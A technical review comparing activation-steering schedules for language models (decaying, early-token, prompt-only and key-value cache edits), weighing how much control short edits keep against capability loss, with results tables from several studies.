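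The falling strength may also be evidence for the text channel. In the formula as written, p comes from the unsteered model reading the words generated under steering. If the program recomputed the cache without steering, only those words carry the influence of steering into p at each step, and a small divergence means that they lead the unsteered model to much the same prediction as steering would. However, part of the fall could be due to the vectors Δᵢ becoming somewhat weaker in later steps, since a weaker vector changes the predictions less regardless of the text.

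### A strength that decays within a few words

A schedule can fade much faster than Dim. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used one to make the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters reason step by step about school maths problems. The strength at generation step t, counted from zero, was

αₜ = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

where ω and k set how quickly it falls. Xie chose k = 3 or 4 and very high starting strengths, 600 for the smaller model and 400 for the larger, so that the strength reached 1 after about eight or nine steps. With α = 600, k = 3 and ω = 1 (a value chosen here for illustration), the first five strengths are 600, 75, 22, 9 and 5. The second token receives an eighth of the first token's strength. Although the formula never reaches zero, this is in practice an edit to the first few tokens.

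Xie rescaled the hidden state to its original length after each addition, so a high strength turns the state toward the vector without making it longer. For a hidden state of length 200 and a perpendicular vector of length 1, the cosine similarity between the edited state and the vector would be 0.95 at a strength of 600, 0.35 at 75 and 0.11 at 22. A strength of 600 would therefore replace most of the state's original direction, while 22 would barely change it.

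Xie compared steering vectors from two sources. One was the average difference in hidden states between questions with and without worked examples. The other was a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. Xie looked for features that were often among the most active at the final prompt token when the prompt included worked examples but not when it didn't, and steered with a single feature.

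Constant steering with such a feature often produced repeated words, as in "Since Since Since". Xie reports that decaying the steering gave more stable text and step-by-step solutions, and better maths results than with the average difference. The idea was to start the model on a chain of reasoning and then let it solve the problem without further help. This suits a task where step-by-step reasoning mostly needs a trigger and the later words must depend on the arithmetic rather than the steering.

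Constant steering worked in some of Xie's experiments. Xie used no decay in tests of simple instructions, such as writing only in lowercase. Two autoencoder features, applied at a fairly high strength, produced all-lowercase answers in 91% and 92% of cases, compared with 80% when the prompt asked for lowercase. Steering with the average difference reached 96%. A single capital makes a lowercase answer fail, so there is more reason to keep steering than with a maths solution. Xie did not test whether a lowercase opening would have been enough.

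A test with JSON, a format for structured data, comes closer to comparing the effect of the words with that of the steering. Under constant steering with the average difference, 97.6% of answers were valid, and every one began with "fastjson". Xie then switched steering off and added that word to the prompt, which worked less well, so the opening word alone did not account for the whole effect. The rest could have come from altered states in the cache or from steering the later tokens. Constant steering supplied both, so the experiment cannot separate them.

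*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) varied when steering began in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on maths problems, also using autoencoder features linked to reasoning. Earlier interventions consistently had stronger effects. Without steering, the most probable first tokens included "$", "16" and "12", which begin a direct answer with no working. Some of those answers ended after about three tokens, so a later edit had little or nothing left to change. These results show that a reasoning edit should start early, but not how soon it can stop.

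### Collapse under constant steering

Constant steering can make a model repeat itself. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines this failure systematically in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the constant-steering method of Panickssery and colleagues. It sets separate numerical criteria for repetition collapse and truncation collapse, in which, as the name suggests, answers break off early. Across seven behaviours relevant to alignment, collapse could set in abruptly. The risk depended on the behaviour as well as the steering strength, and could differ between increasing a behaviour and decreasing it.

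Steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the effect of steering. This result is the opposite of what Scalena and colleagues found for Start, and it covers more behaviours. However, the abstract gives only the direction of the result, not its size, and "early tokens" may well mean more than one. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that several tokens work better than one, but doesn't confirm it.

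The study is listed on the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, but this does not prove that it passed review for the main programme. The site also lists posters from side events, such as *Attractor Momentum* (Troper, 2026), from a symposium held alongside the 2026 conference.

A constant vector favours the same words at every step, and each repetition also becomes part of the text that the model continues. Stopping the steering early could prevent repetition because the vector no longer favours those words. But if the model is already in a loop by then, the text it has written will favour further repetition.

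### Early steering or simply less steering

A schedule that stops early also edits fewer tokens, and that alone might explain the better text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tested sparse steering that did not favor the opening. It steered each token with probability p, and a variant made the random choice for blocks of tokens instead. In tests on reducing toxicity and expressing emotions, across two model families, steering a fraction of the tokens kept most of the effect of steering all of them and gave a better balance between control and fluency. Here too, the best steering strength rose as p fell.

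*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) measured the damage by steering Llama 3.1 8B toward less toxic text while it answered ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. It compared full steering with a method that edits only some of the tokens. In the table, repetition is the rate of repeated three-word sequences, and variety is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. The last column shows how often another model, GPT-5-mini, chose the steered answer over the unsteered one, so a value below 50 favours the unsteered answer.

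| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | Repetition | Variety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 | – |
| 20% | 27.2 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 39.6 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 38.2 |
| 80% | 44.1 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 37.4 |
| All | 48.6 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 38.4 |

Steering a fifth of the tokens avoided most of the rise in perplexity and repetition. But the four win rates from GPT-5-mini, one of the judges, differed by less than their reported spread of about three points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a slightly higher win rate, 42.3 compared with 39.6 under full steering. Asking for the property in the prompt instead gave a win rate of about 50 and a perplexity of 24.1. So less steering can remove the visible signs of damage and still leave answers that a judge rates below the originals.

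These results weaken one argument for opening-only steering, because a short edit at the start could produce cleaner text even if the opening is not a special place to steer. But they do not show that the effect lasts after steering ends. With p = 0.2, an average of one token in five is steered until the end of the answer, and each steered token can renew the concept. To test whether the position of the edits matters, an experiment would need to compare the same number of edits concentrated at the start and scattered through the answer, using the best strength for each.

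For some concepts, the opening may not be the best place to steer. Tense, for example, appears mainly in verbs, so an edit at the first word may have to last until the model generates a verb. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered grammatical tense and aspect (the difference between "snowed" and "was snowing") at several positions, including the final prompt token, the generated token just before a verb, the first token of the verb and every generated verb token. The methods mostly raised perplexity only slightly, but text quality collapsed when steering aspect in free generation by Qwen-7B. The effect of a steering schedule on text quality can therefore depend on the model and task.

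### Why the studies cannot be ranked against each other

The main experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect how long a concept lasts.

| Study | Model | Source of the vector | Schedule of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Prompts with and without the property, one vector per step | One step |
| Xie | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Autoencoder feature or average difference | Rapid decay |
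| *Generation Collapse* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average difference between contrasting examples | Early tokens |
| *A Coin Flip Per Token* | Two model families | Autoencoder features | Random tokens throughout |

These experiments don't measure steering strength in a common unit. In the experiments of Scalena and colleagues, a strength of 1 changes every attention head in every layer by as much as a set of examples would. Xie's strength of 600 multiplies one direction at one layer, about three quarters of the way up the model, and rescaling then undoes any change in the hidden state's length. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* notes that the usual size of hidden states differs between models and between layers within a model, which changes the strength needed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* found that the tolerable strength also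 depends on which tokens are edited.

The design of Scalena and colleagues may also have favoured constant steering. Their Fixed schedule used a vector computed separately for each step, so each edit suited its position. Most constant steering repeats one vector throughout, which may fit later positions less well and do more harm there. A short edit would more easily outperform that kind of constant steering.

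The negative result is still credible for the case it covers, a single edited step in one 7-billion-parameter model. Zhu and Zhu later found that steering even one token often kept much of the effect of constant steering, but they used other models, tasks and vectors. The two findings are compatible if success depends on how strongly the first word determines the rest of the answer. For example, "Sorry" almost always leads to a refusal, but "Due" can lead to an answer in either of two languages.

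## Experiments on how much control a short edit keeps and how much capability it spares

Zhu and Zhu report success with short edits, based on tests of both control and capability. The short edits generally did less harm than constant steering to the models' ability to answer exam questions and solve maths problems.

### Five tasks, four models and two ways of steering

Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. They steered only the final prompt token, that token plus the first four generated tokens, or every token from the final prompt token onward. They measured control on five tasks and measured capability with steering on.

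| Task | Test inputs | What counts as control | Capability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | A refusal or a harmless answer | MMLU-Pro |
| Sentiment | Negative sentences (SST-2) | A clearly positive response | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | Impolite messages (PoliteGuard) | A clearly courteous response | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | Maths problems (MATH-500) | A last line "The answer is" with the answer in a box | Correct answers |
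| Plain answer | Maths problems (MATH-500) | The same last line with the answer in plain text | Correct answers |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The box is the LaTeX command \boxed{}, which many maths datasets use to mark a final answer.

They ran these tests with additive steering and with a method called COAST. COAST turns the hidden state h until it makes a chosen angle θ with the steering vector r, and keeps its length the same:

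‖h′‖ = ‖h‖ and cos(h′, r) = cos θ

Many hidden states meet both conditions. COAST picks the one that disturbs the model's other features least, according to a weighting estimated from ordinary hidden states. For a hidden state of length 200 and an angle of 30°, the edited state has a component of about 173 along the steering vector and 100 perpendicular to it.

For each model, concept and steering method, Zhu and Zhu tried nine layers and either four strengths or five angles. They set aside 50 examples for tuning and chose the setting that gave the most control while the model kept at least 80% of its unsteered capability score. If a model answers 50% of the exam questions correctly without steering, it must score at least 40% with the chosen setting.

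This rule prioritizes control, so it would select a setting with 71% control and 40% capability over one with 70% control and 49% capability. How much a schedule appears to reduce capability therefore depends partly on how much loss the rule allows for a little more control.

An automated judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, read each response and returned either the target label or "OTHERS". Its instructions left out the steering method and strength, and required the label "OTHERS" for empty or unintelligible responses.

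### How much control one or five tokens kept

The most detailed comparison covers safety on OLMo 3 7B. A short edit kept most of the safety gained from constant steering and preserved more of the MMLU-Pro score. Longer edits added a little control but reduced capability more. Making the edit stronger partly made up for making it shorter. Under constant steering, increasing the strength improved safety only a little and reduced capability a lot.

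Zhu and Zhu show this comparison at several strengths, so it does not depend entirely on their selection rule. Steering one or five tokens gave the better Pareto frontier, the set of results where no other setting gives more control without losing capability. They plot the scores and describe them in words such as "most" and "modest", so their text is enough to rank the schedules but not to estimate the difference precisely.

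The pattern was much the same across the four models in the wider comparison, although constant steering gave stronger control in some cases. A system prompt that asked for the behaviour did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, so a developer who wants politer answers may have little reason to steer. Steering gave stronger control than the prompt on safety and plain answers.

Safety is a favourable case for a short edit because a refusal usually begins with words that rarely open a compliant answer. The sentiment and politeness results extend the finding to concepts with less distinctive openings, but the judge gave each response a single label. The judge may well call an answer polite if it opens with warm thanks and continues in a neutral tone. These two tasks therefore test whether a short edit can produce the target label, but give little information about how long the tone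 lasts.

### A format that appears only after the reasoning

The format tasks test persistence better because the behaviour comes at the end. The model first works through a maths problem, in up to 4,096 tokens, and only then writes the line that the judge checks. In the short schedules, steering stops by the fifth token.

To make each format vector, Zhu and Zhu ran 50 problems with and without a format instruction after the problem. The vector is the average change that the instruction causes in the model's activations at the final prompt token. They chose the layer and strength on another 50 problems and tested on the remaining 400.

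The judge accepted a response only if it ended with the exact phrase. Even so, short edits often controlled the final line effectively while preserving more maths accuracy than constant steering. This is the strongest behavioural evidence in the study that an early edit can affect words written much later, but it does not establish whether the text or the cache carries the format that far.

Prompting worked well for boxed answers, but a short steering edit worked better than prompting for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to answer plainly has to override that tendency. If so, the plain format is the harder test for a short edit.

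However, the comparison with prompting did not keep the instruction in the same position. The researchers made the format vector from instructions placed after the problem, but the prompting baseline put the instruction before the problem, in a system message. An instruction right before the answer might have controlled the format better, so part of steering's advantage could come from the position of the instructions used to make the vector.

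The format also only has to appear in a single line at the end, so the edit does not need to influence the hundreds of words of reasoning before it. A concept that must appear throughout, such as a language, could be harder to maintain with a short edit.

### Fading and adaptive schedules

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also compared short edits with linear and exponential fading and with two adaptive rules. One was the rule by Scalena and colleagues that sets the strength from the difference between steered and unsteered predictions. The other, Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the current hidden state how strongly the concept is present:

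cₜ = A · (1 − p(hₜ) + β)

Here p(hₜ) is the probe's score between 0 and 1. This experiment uses A = 12 and β = 0, so a score of 0.25 gives a strength of 9 and a score of 0.95 gives 0.6. ACT therefore steers strongly when the concept is missing and weakly once it appears.

Constant steering and the other schedules gave more control than short edits in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and capability. Steering only the first token usually spared more capability and gave less control than steering the first five. These results support short edits when capability is the priority, but a developer who needs the most control may prefer a longer schedule.

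The adaptive rules may have been at a disadvantage. Zhu and Zhu selected the strength of Prefix Steering for each model and concept, but they kept the adaptive rules' constants from the original papers (a maximum strength of 2 for one rule and A = 12 for the other). Those constants came from experiments with other models and vectors. Tuning them for each model and concept might have changed the ranking.

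### Does the design favour short edits?

The strengths available for additive steering were far apart. If the hidden state is perpendicular to the steering vector and has typical length, adding the vector at relative strength s gives the edited state a cosine similarity of s/√(1 + s²) with the vector.

| Relative strength | Cosine similarity after the edit |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
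| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.995 |

Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 increases the rotation from a slight turn to 45 degrees. Constant steering repeats its edit hundreds of times, so its best strength may well lie in the untested range between these two values. The model can tolerate a large edit more easily when it is made only once. COAST's angles are more evenly spaced, so its results are a useful check on this problem.

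The source of the vectors may also help short edits. All of them came from hidden states at the final prompt token, where Prefix Steering begins. Constant steering adds the same vector to tokens in the middle of an answer, whose hidden states may differ considerably. A vector averaged over generated tokens might have done less harm there.

Fifty examples is a small sample for choosing a setting. A model with a true accuracy of 50% will score between about 36% and 64% on most random sets of 50 questions. The 40% floor from the earlier example lies inside this range, so a damaging setting could pass by chance, or a good one could fail. Comparing steered and unsteered answers to the same questions removes only some of this noise.

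All the answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Suppose steering raises the probability of "Sorry" as the first word from 40% to 60%, and the only alternative is "Here". Greedy decoding would then switch every opening from "Here" to "Sorry", whereas random sampling would switch only a fifth of them. Random sampling also adds a small chance, at each later word, that the answer drifts away from the concept. Steering could therefore have weaker and less lasting effects in products that sample their words.

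On the concept tasks, answers stopped at 512 tokens. That is enough for most refusals and short replies, but too short to test whether politeness lasts through a long document or a conversation with several turns. Zhu and Zhu call for tests with longer answers and with tasks that need control at several stages.

The safety measure also does not penalize unnecessary refusals. The safety task contains only harmful requests, and the judge labels any refusal of them as safe, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly on control. Its MMLU-Pro score would fall if it also refused exam questions, but the experiment does not test harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

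A short edit that works on Qwen3 and OLMo 3, the two model families tested, could still fail on another model. *Steering off Course* (2025) tried several existing steering methods, including function vectors, on models that earlier work had not covered and found large differences in how well they worked.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Researchers can also train a vector specifically for a short edit, rather than apply an ordinary vector to fewer tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Prompt-Only Steering Vector (PrOSV), which edits a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and none of the generated tokens.

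Each concept's vector is trained on 72 ordinary requests paired with answers that work the concept in. In one example, the request is for colours that go with Christmas, and the target answer describes red and green in terms of biochemical compounds. Training adjusts the vector's direction and strength so that the edited model assigns a high probability to the target answers.

Earlier methods often trained only a steering vector's direction and searched for a strength afterwards. When training kept the strength fixed at 1, the vectors barely worked. Based on a mathematical analysis of training in very wide networks, Bao and colleagues started with a large strength, proportional to the square root of the number of entries in a hidden state. The analysis also indicated that the learning rates of strength and direction should be inversely proportional.

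The first experiment varied which tokens were edited, using ten concepts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B. The concept score measures how well the answer includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept score, fluency and relevance to the request, so it is low if any of the three is low. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and each entry is the best value from the settings tried.

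| Edited tokens | Concept score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First two of the prompt | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Last two of the prompt | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| First two and last two | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| First four and last four | 1.30 | 1.13 |

Editing the whole prompt inserted the concept most strongly but produced worse answers, so an edit can cover too much even when it leaves the generated tokens alone. Editing only the last two prompt tokens matched the concept score of steering everything, which fits the choice of the final prompt token in Prefix Steering. On Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, however, steering everything gave a higher concept score, 0.97 compared with 0.82 for steering the first two and last two tokens.

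The main test used AxBench, a benchmark with hundreds of concepts. Bao and colleagues trained their best vectors on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. With these vectors, PrOSV averaged 0.803 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.905 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors trained in the same way for the whole sequence averaged 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982. Scores for individual concepts varied by about 0.35 around these averages, so PrOSV's advantage is slight on the Gemma models and clearer on Qwen. A prompt did better than PrOSV on Gemma 2 9B, scoring 1.075.

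These answers had at most 128 tokens, an even shorter test than the 512 of Zhu and Zhu.

### Capability and resistance at matched control

Bao and colleagues also measured how steering affects other abilities by asking the model exam questions and school maths problems while steering toward unrelated concepts. In a separate test, they rewrote requests to tell the model to avoid the concept and checked whether steering could override the instruction. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B with vectors trained only on answers that contain the concept.

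| Method | Exam accuracy | Maths accuracy | Overall score against the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Prompt | 63.8% | 93.4% | 0.125 |
| Whole sequence, full strength | 41.1% | 6.6% | 0.914 |
| Whole sequence, 80% strength | 51.5% | 32.7% | 0.665 |
| Whole sequence, half strength | 62.7% | 82.0% | 0.149 |
| PrOSV | 58.4% | 78.2% | 0.707 |

Halving the strength of whole-sequence steering raised maths accuracy from 6.6% to 82.0%. The additive strengths in Zhu and Zhu's experiments differ by factors of ten. If constant steering on their models is as sensitive to strength, a finer search could have found a much less damaging setting.

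Yet PrOSV's short edit gave a better trade-off between control and maths accuracy than weakening whole-sequence steering did, at least for trained vectors. At 80% strength, whole-sequence steering resisted the counter-instruction slightly less well than PrOSV, and the model solved fewer than half as many maths problems. When whole-sequence steering was weak enough to match PrOSV's maths accuracy, it had almost no effect against the instruction.

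Some of the apparent loss in maths comes from the scoring. When the concept concerned programming, the model sometimes wrote code that would compute the right result but did not state the number, and the researchers marked these answers wrong.

The maths prompts also showed that the short edit can lose control of smaller models. Each prompt included five worked examples, and the prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 20 in the main test. On Gemma 2 2B, PrOSV's concept score was only 0.33, while whole-sequence steering reached 1.18. On Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 0.51 and 0.96. On Qwen2.5-32B, both methods scored about 1.02. The worked examples probably gave the model strong evidence that an ordinary solution should follow, and the short edit was too weak to outweigh it on the smaller models.

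To find the cause of the damage, Bao and colleagues examined the attention weights of Gemma 2 2B on one request about baking a cake. Under whole-sequence steering, three of the eight heads at the examined layer almost stopped attending to the request and attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. Under PrOSV, attention stayed close to that of the unsteered model. This is only one example, but the loss of attention to the request would explain how continued steering can produce fluent text that answers the question badly.

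*Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026) gives an example in which a model was steered toward mentions of video and multimedia. When steered throughout, the model made the nonsensical claim that a printed book on clear thinking incorporated videos. With a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV), it still mentioned videos but in a way that made sense, saying that the book's ideas often served as the basis for them.

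### Whether ordinary vectors can be reused on the prompt

Bao and colleagues state that vectors made for whole sequences cannot simply serve as prompt-only vectors, because the best directions differ and the user would have to search for a new strength. Zhu and Zhu report good control from ordinary average-difference vectors applied to as little as one token.

The evidence about directions comes from comparing trained vectors. PrOSV and whole-sequence vectors for the same concept had cosine similarities between 0 and 0.25, so training evidently produced different directions for the two uses. This does not show that a whole-sequence vector would fail when applied to the prompt, because a direction that differs from the best one may still work. The comparison also omits average-difference vectors, and Bao and colleagues leave the right strengths and directions for untrained vectors to future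 work.

The two studies agree that needing a new strength is a practical drawback. Zhu and Zhu tuned the strength on examples for each model and concept. PrOSV avoids this search after training but needs example answers for every concept, whereas an average-difference vector requires the search but no training.

Where a vector was extracted may explain more of the disagreement. Belitsky and colleagues found that editing the cache usually worked best at the same token where they had extracted their vectors. Zhu and Zhu met this condition in one-token steering because they extracted and applied their vectors at the final prompt token. A vector trained for use across hundreds of different tokens does not meet it.

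In a chat model, the first and last prompt tokens are usually fixed markers, such as the one that opens the model's turn. Bao argues that their hidden states therefore vary little between prompts, which would let a fixed vector have nearly the same effect as a method that adapts its edit to each hidden state. In a test on one concept, the directions learned with the two methods had a cosine similarity above 96%.

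Finally, the tasks differ in how likely the target text is once the answer has begun. A refusal or a polite reply is likely after the right opening, but an account of Christmas colours that keeps returning to biochemistry is improbable after almost any opening, so training the vector may help more there. Ordinary average-difference vectors scored only 0.297 and 0.322 on the two Gemma models in AxBench, even when applied to the whole sequence. Neither study tested both kinds of vector on the same few tokens and concepts, which would settle how far ordinary ones can be reused.

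### Editing the cache once

In step-by-step reasoning, much of steering's effect may occur at the start of the response. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained to improve reasoning and found that the last-layer vector acted mostly on the first generated token, where it favoured words such as "To" and "Step". The vector one layer below favoured words and symbols that structure a solution, so training also had effects beyond the opening.

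Belitsky and colleagues tried to start such reasoning with their one-time edit of the cache. They compared prompts whose examples contained worked reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answer. At each layer, the average differences in the stored keys and values gave the vectors S_K and S_V that they added to the cache:

K′ = K + c_K·S_K and V′ = V + c_V·S_V

In tests on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the best strengths were about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. Varying either strength changed accuracy by only a few points.

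The experiments covered six models with up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions about science, everyday knowledge and school maths. Under greedy decoding, cache steering was more accurate than the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and more accurate than constant activation steering in 19. It beat the instruction "Let's think step by step" in 13, so it was about as good as a short prompt. The comparison with activation steering is less certain, because activation steering was tried at only three strengths and in a few middle layers.

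With random sampling, cache steering improved on the unsteered model in 14 of 24 combinations, but in only one of six on the school maths questions. This somewhat supports the worry about greedy decoding, although accuracy only indirectly measures whether the model reasoned step by step.

Answer length is more direct evidence of a lasting effect. Cache steering raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. The other models showed the same pattern. But more reasoning did not always help. One question asked how the windshield wiper had helped people. The unsteered 1-billion-parameter Llama correctly chose safer driving in bad weather. After cache steering, it reasoned at length about time lost stopping and starting the car and wrongly chose the option that the wiper kept people from driving too fast.

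On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the edit raised accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6% on a selection of hard maths problems and from 40.4% to 45.0% on graduate-level science questions. A step-by-step prompt gave the same 45.0% on the science questions but lowered the maths score to 62.7%. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without the edit, compared with about 15 under constant activation steering.

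Belitsky and colleagues tested whether one edit could impose a particular structure on a model's reasoning. They made vectors for five styles and applied each to a 360-million-parameter model as it answered 20 science questions. The model used the intended style in 95% of answers for numbered steps, 95% for chains of cause and effect, 90% for analogies, 35% for a stated strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for premises marked in square brackets.

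The failures usually began correctly. All the strategy answers opened with "Strategy:", but many then repeated that word in a loop, which the researchers attribute to excessive steering strength. Most answers in the bracketed style opened with a bracketed word or phrase and then continued as ordinary prose. The researchers suspect that this format is rare in the model's training data. If so, the model had not learned enough about how such texts continue, and one bracketed phrase was too little to sustain the style.

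## Experiments that separate the effect of the text from the effect of stored hidden states

When Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache and their small model began its answer with "Strategy:", either the text it had already written or the stored hidden states could have kept it in that style. Two studies from 2026 separated these effects by holding the words fixed and changing only the cache. Their results appear at first to conflict.

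### How a clean re-reading works

A clean re-reading has four steps:

1. Let the model write under steering, and keep both the tokens and the cache.
2. Run the same tokens through the model again from the start of the prompt, with steering off. This builds a clean cache.
3. Give the model the same next input, such as a question, once with each cache. Steering stays off both times.
4. Compare the probabilities of the model's next words.

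The weights and the words are the same in both runs, so any difference in step 4 comes from the cache. The second pass has to begin at or before the first edited token. If the edit fell on the final prompt token and the researcher recomputed only the answer, the answer's tokens would still attend to the edited prompt entry, so the new cache would not be clean.

A re-reading also needs a baseline of unsteered words, because the prompt alone might have made the answer polite.

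### Choosing between two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser wanted to know whether models act on pleasant and unpleasant internal states or only on the pleasant and unpleasant words they have written, so they separated the two effects. They tested seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and OLMo-2-32B.

Each session uses two meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over 12 turns the model visits each zone six times, and each time it responds to a request for a few sentences about its present experience there. Steering is on only in one randomly chosen zone, both while the model processes the request and while it writes its reply. Then, with steering off, the model has to choose which zone to continue in.

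A dose of d = 1 adds the vector in the pleasant direction, and d = −1 adds it in the unpleasant direction at the same length. That length was 0.30 times the length of a typical hidden state in OLMo and the three Qwen models, 0.15 in Gemma, 0.60 in Llama and 0.70 in Mistral. Berg and Kaiser looked for the strongest dose at which each model still wrote coherent text with a detectable shift in tone. For example, OLMo described one zone as a place of crushing silence and flickering lights at d = −1, and described a walk through a serene forest at d = 1.

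They measure the preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U as m = log p_S − log p_U, where p_S and p_U are the probabilities of the two names. The text effect is m with the clean cache, and the hidden-state effect is how much m rises when the model keeps the original cache instead.

Measuring the text effect requires no separate baseline here. The steered zone is chosen at random, so the average preference at dose zero should be zero.

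In 300 sessions with OLMo-2-32B, the steered zone's descriptions became more pleasant as the dose rose, and the model favoured that zone more. Part of this effect remained after the clean re-reading, so the words alone could shift the choice. The preference generally rose more steeply with dose when the model kept the original cache, so the stored hidden states also contributed. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

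### What the words alone preserve

Researchers can also use a clean re-reading to look for traces of steering in the model's hidden states. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, did this with random vectors, which have no intended meaning, to mark a text so that its origin could later be recognised. Each vector was zero in 99.7% of its entries, and they added it at the middle layer at every generated token, for up to 512 tokens. They then ran the finished text through the same model without steering and tried to tell from its hidden states which of two vectors they had used.

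The simplest method compares the hidden state at each token with both vectors and picks the vector with the higher cosine similarity. It was right for 62.9% of single tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. Voting across all the tokens of a text raised accuracy to 84.6%. A small trained classifier reached 90.5% for single tokens and 99.1% for whole texts. It still identified 89.3% of the texts after another program had paraphrased them.

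So the text restores part of the state that steering imposed, even though the vector has no meaning and Ardoin and colleagues saw no obvious trace of it in the text. Finding a concept in hidden states long after steering stops therefore does not show that the cache carried it there.

The results are less encouraging for opening-only steering, because the classifier was close to chance on the earliest tokens of a text and became accurate only later. Five words written under a random vector would probably leave almost no signature. A vector that produces a telling word such as "Sorry" could leave a much clearer one, but these experiments did not test that. Even a signature that a classifier can recover may not influence what the model writes next.

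Berg and Kaiser made a similar check with a meaningful vector when they chose their doses. They ran each model on its own steered passages with steering off, and tested whether its hidden states had moved along the pleasant–unpleasant direction. They preferred doses that passed this test in both directions, and otherwise used the strongest dose that still gave coherent text.

### Identical words, different caches

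Berg and Kaiser's second design, the fixed-text design, tests whether the hidden-state effect depends on steered words. The model first wrote all 12 descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished conversation through the model again, adding the vector at the tokens of the turns about one zone.

In one example session, the unsteered descriptions presented Zone W6 as a warm room with soft light and Zone H0 as bright and sterile. With a clean cache, the model preferred W6 by 1.78 in log odds. With W6's turns steered at d = 1, the preference was 3.53, so the hidden-state effect was 1.75. If these two names are the only options, the probability of W6 rises from 86% to 97%. The model chose W6 both times, and an effect of this size would change the outcome only where the choice was closer to even.

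Over 160 sessions with OLMo, the average preference rose steadily with the dose. The total rise was about as large as the effect of the stored hidden states in the steered text. The two designs also gave similar estimates in the other models. When Berg and Kaiser ran both designs within one experiment, the estimates differed detectably in three models, by 11% to 16% of the effect. The steered words therefore did little to strengthen or weaken the influence of the stored hidden states.

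Several controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the cache would have had the same effect. In the fixed-text design, 24 random vectors of the same length as the steering vector again had much smaller effects. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow also had smaller effects in the five models with a clear result. When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect changed sign, as expected if the model is responding to pleasantness rather than just repeating the steered name more often. Reversing the vector during the re-reading could make a model reject the zone it had described more pleasantly.

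Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect. In Qwen3-32B, all the evidence came from the question about which zone to avoid. Gemma also responded strongly to random vectors, and its preference for a steered zone tended to fall as the dose grew in either direction. It also became worse at repeating its earlier descriptions word for word, so the edit seems to have disturbed more than the tone. Five models recalled the text about as well at high doses as at low ones, which suggests the stored states can change in tone without losing the content.

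Berg and Kaiser found a hidden-state effect even without a long description, when they replaced each visit with only the statement that the model was now in the zone, followed by an empty reply. The effect stayed positive in all seven models and was larger than that of every random vector in all but Gemma. With one visit instead of six, the effect still exceeded those of the random vectors in five models. Concentrating the same total strength in one visit generally produced a larger effect than spreading it over six. This favours short, strong edits, but a single visit still covers a whole turn, much longer than the one to five tokens of Prefix Steering.

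Of the three models examined, keys carried most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, values carried most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo. Editing only the values could therefore miss much of the effect in some models. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) tested such an edit as a way to set coding style. On only 15 coding tasks, the edit had about half the effect of putting the instruction in the prompt, with scores of 1.93 to 2.47 compared with 3.67 to 3.80. As with Belitsky and colleagues' edit, the model also processed its own altered text as it generated more, so the cache did not produce the whole effect by itself.

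### A cache test with almost no effect

*VERS* describes a method that makes reasoning models check their work less during the long chain of thought they write before answering. The method adds a vector at paragraph breaks, where the model might otherwise start a new check with a word like "Wait". On the GSM8K test of school maths, this shortened Qwen3-1.7B's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

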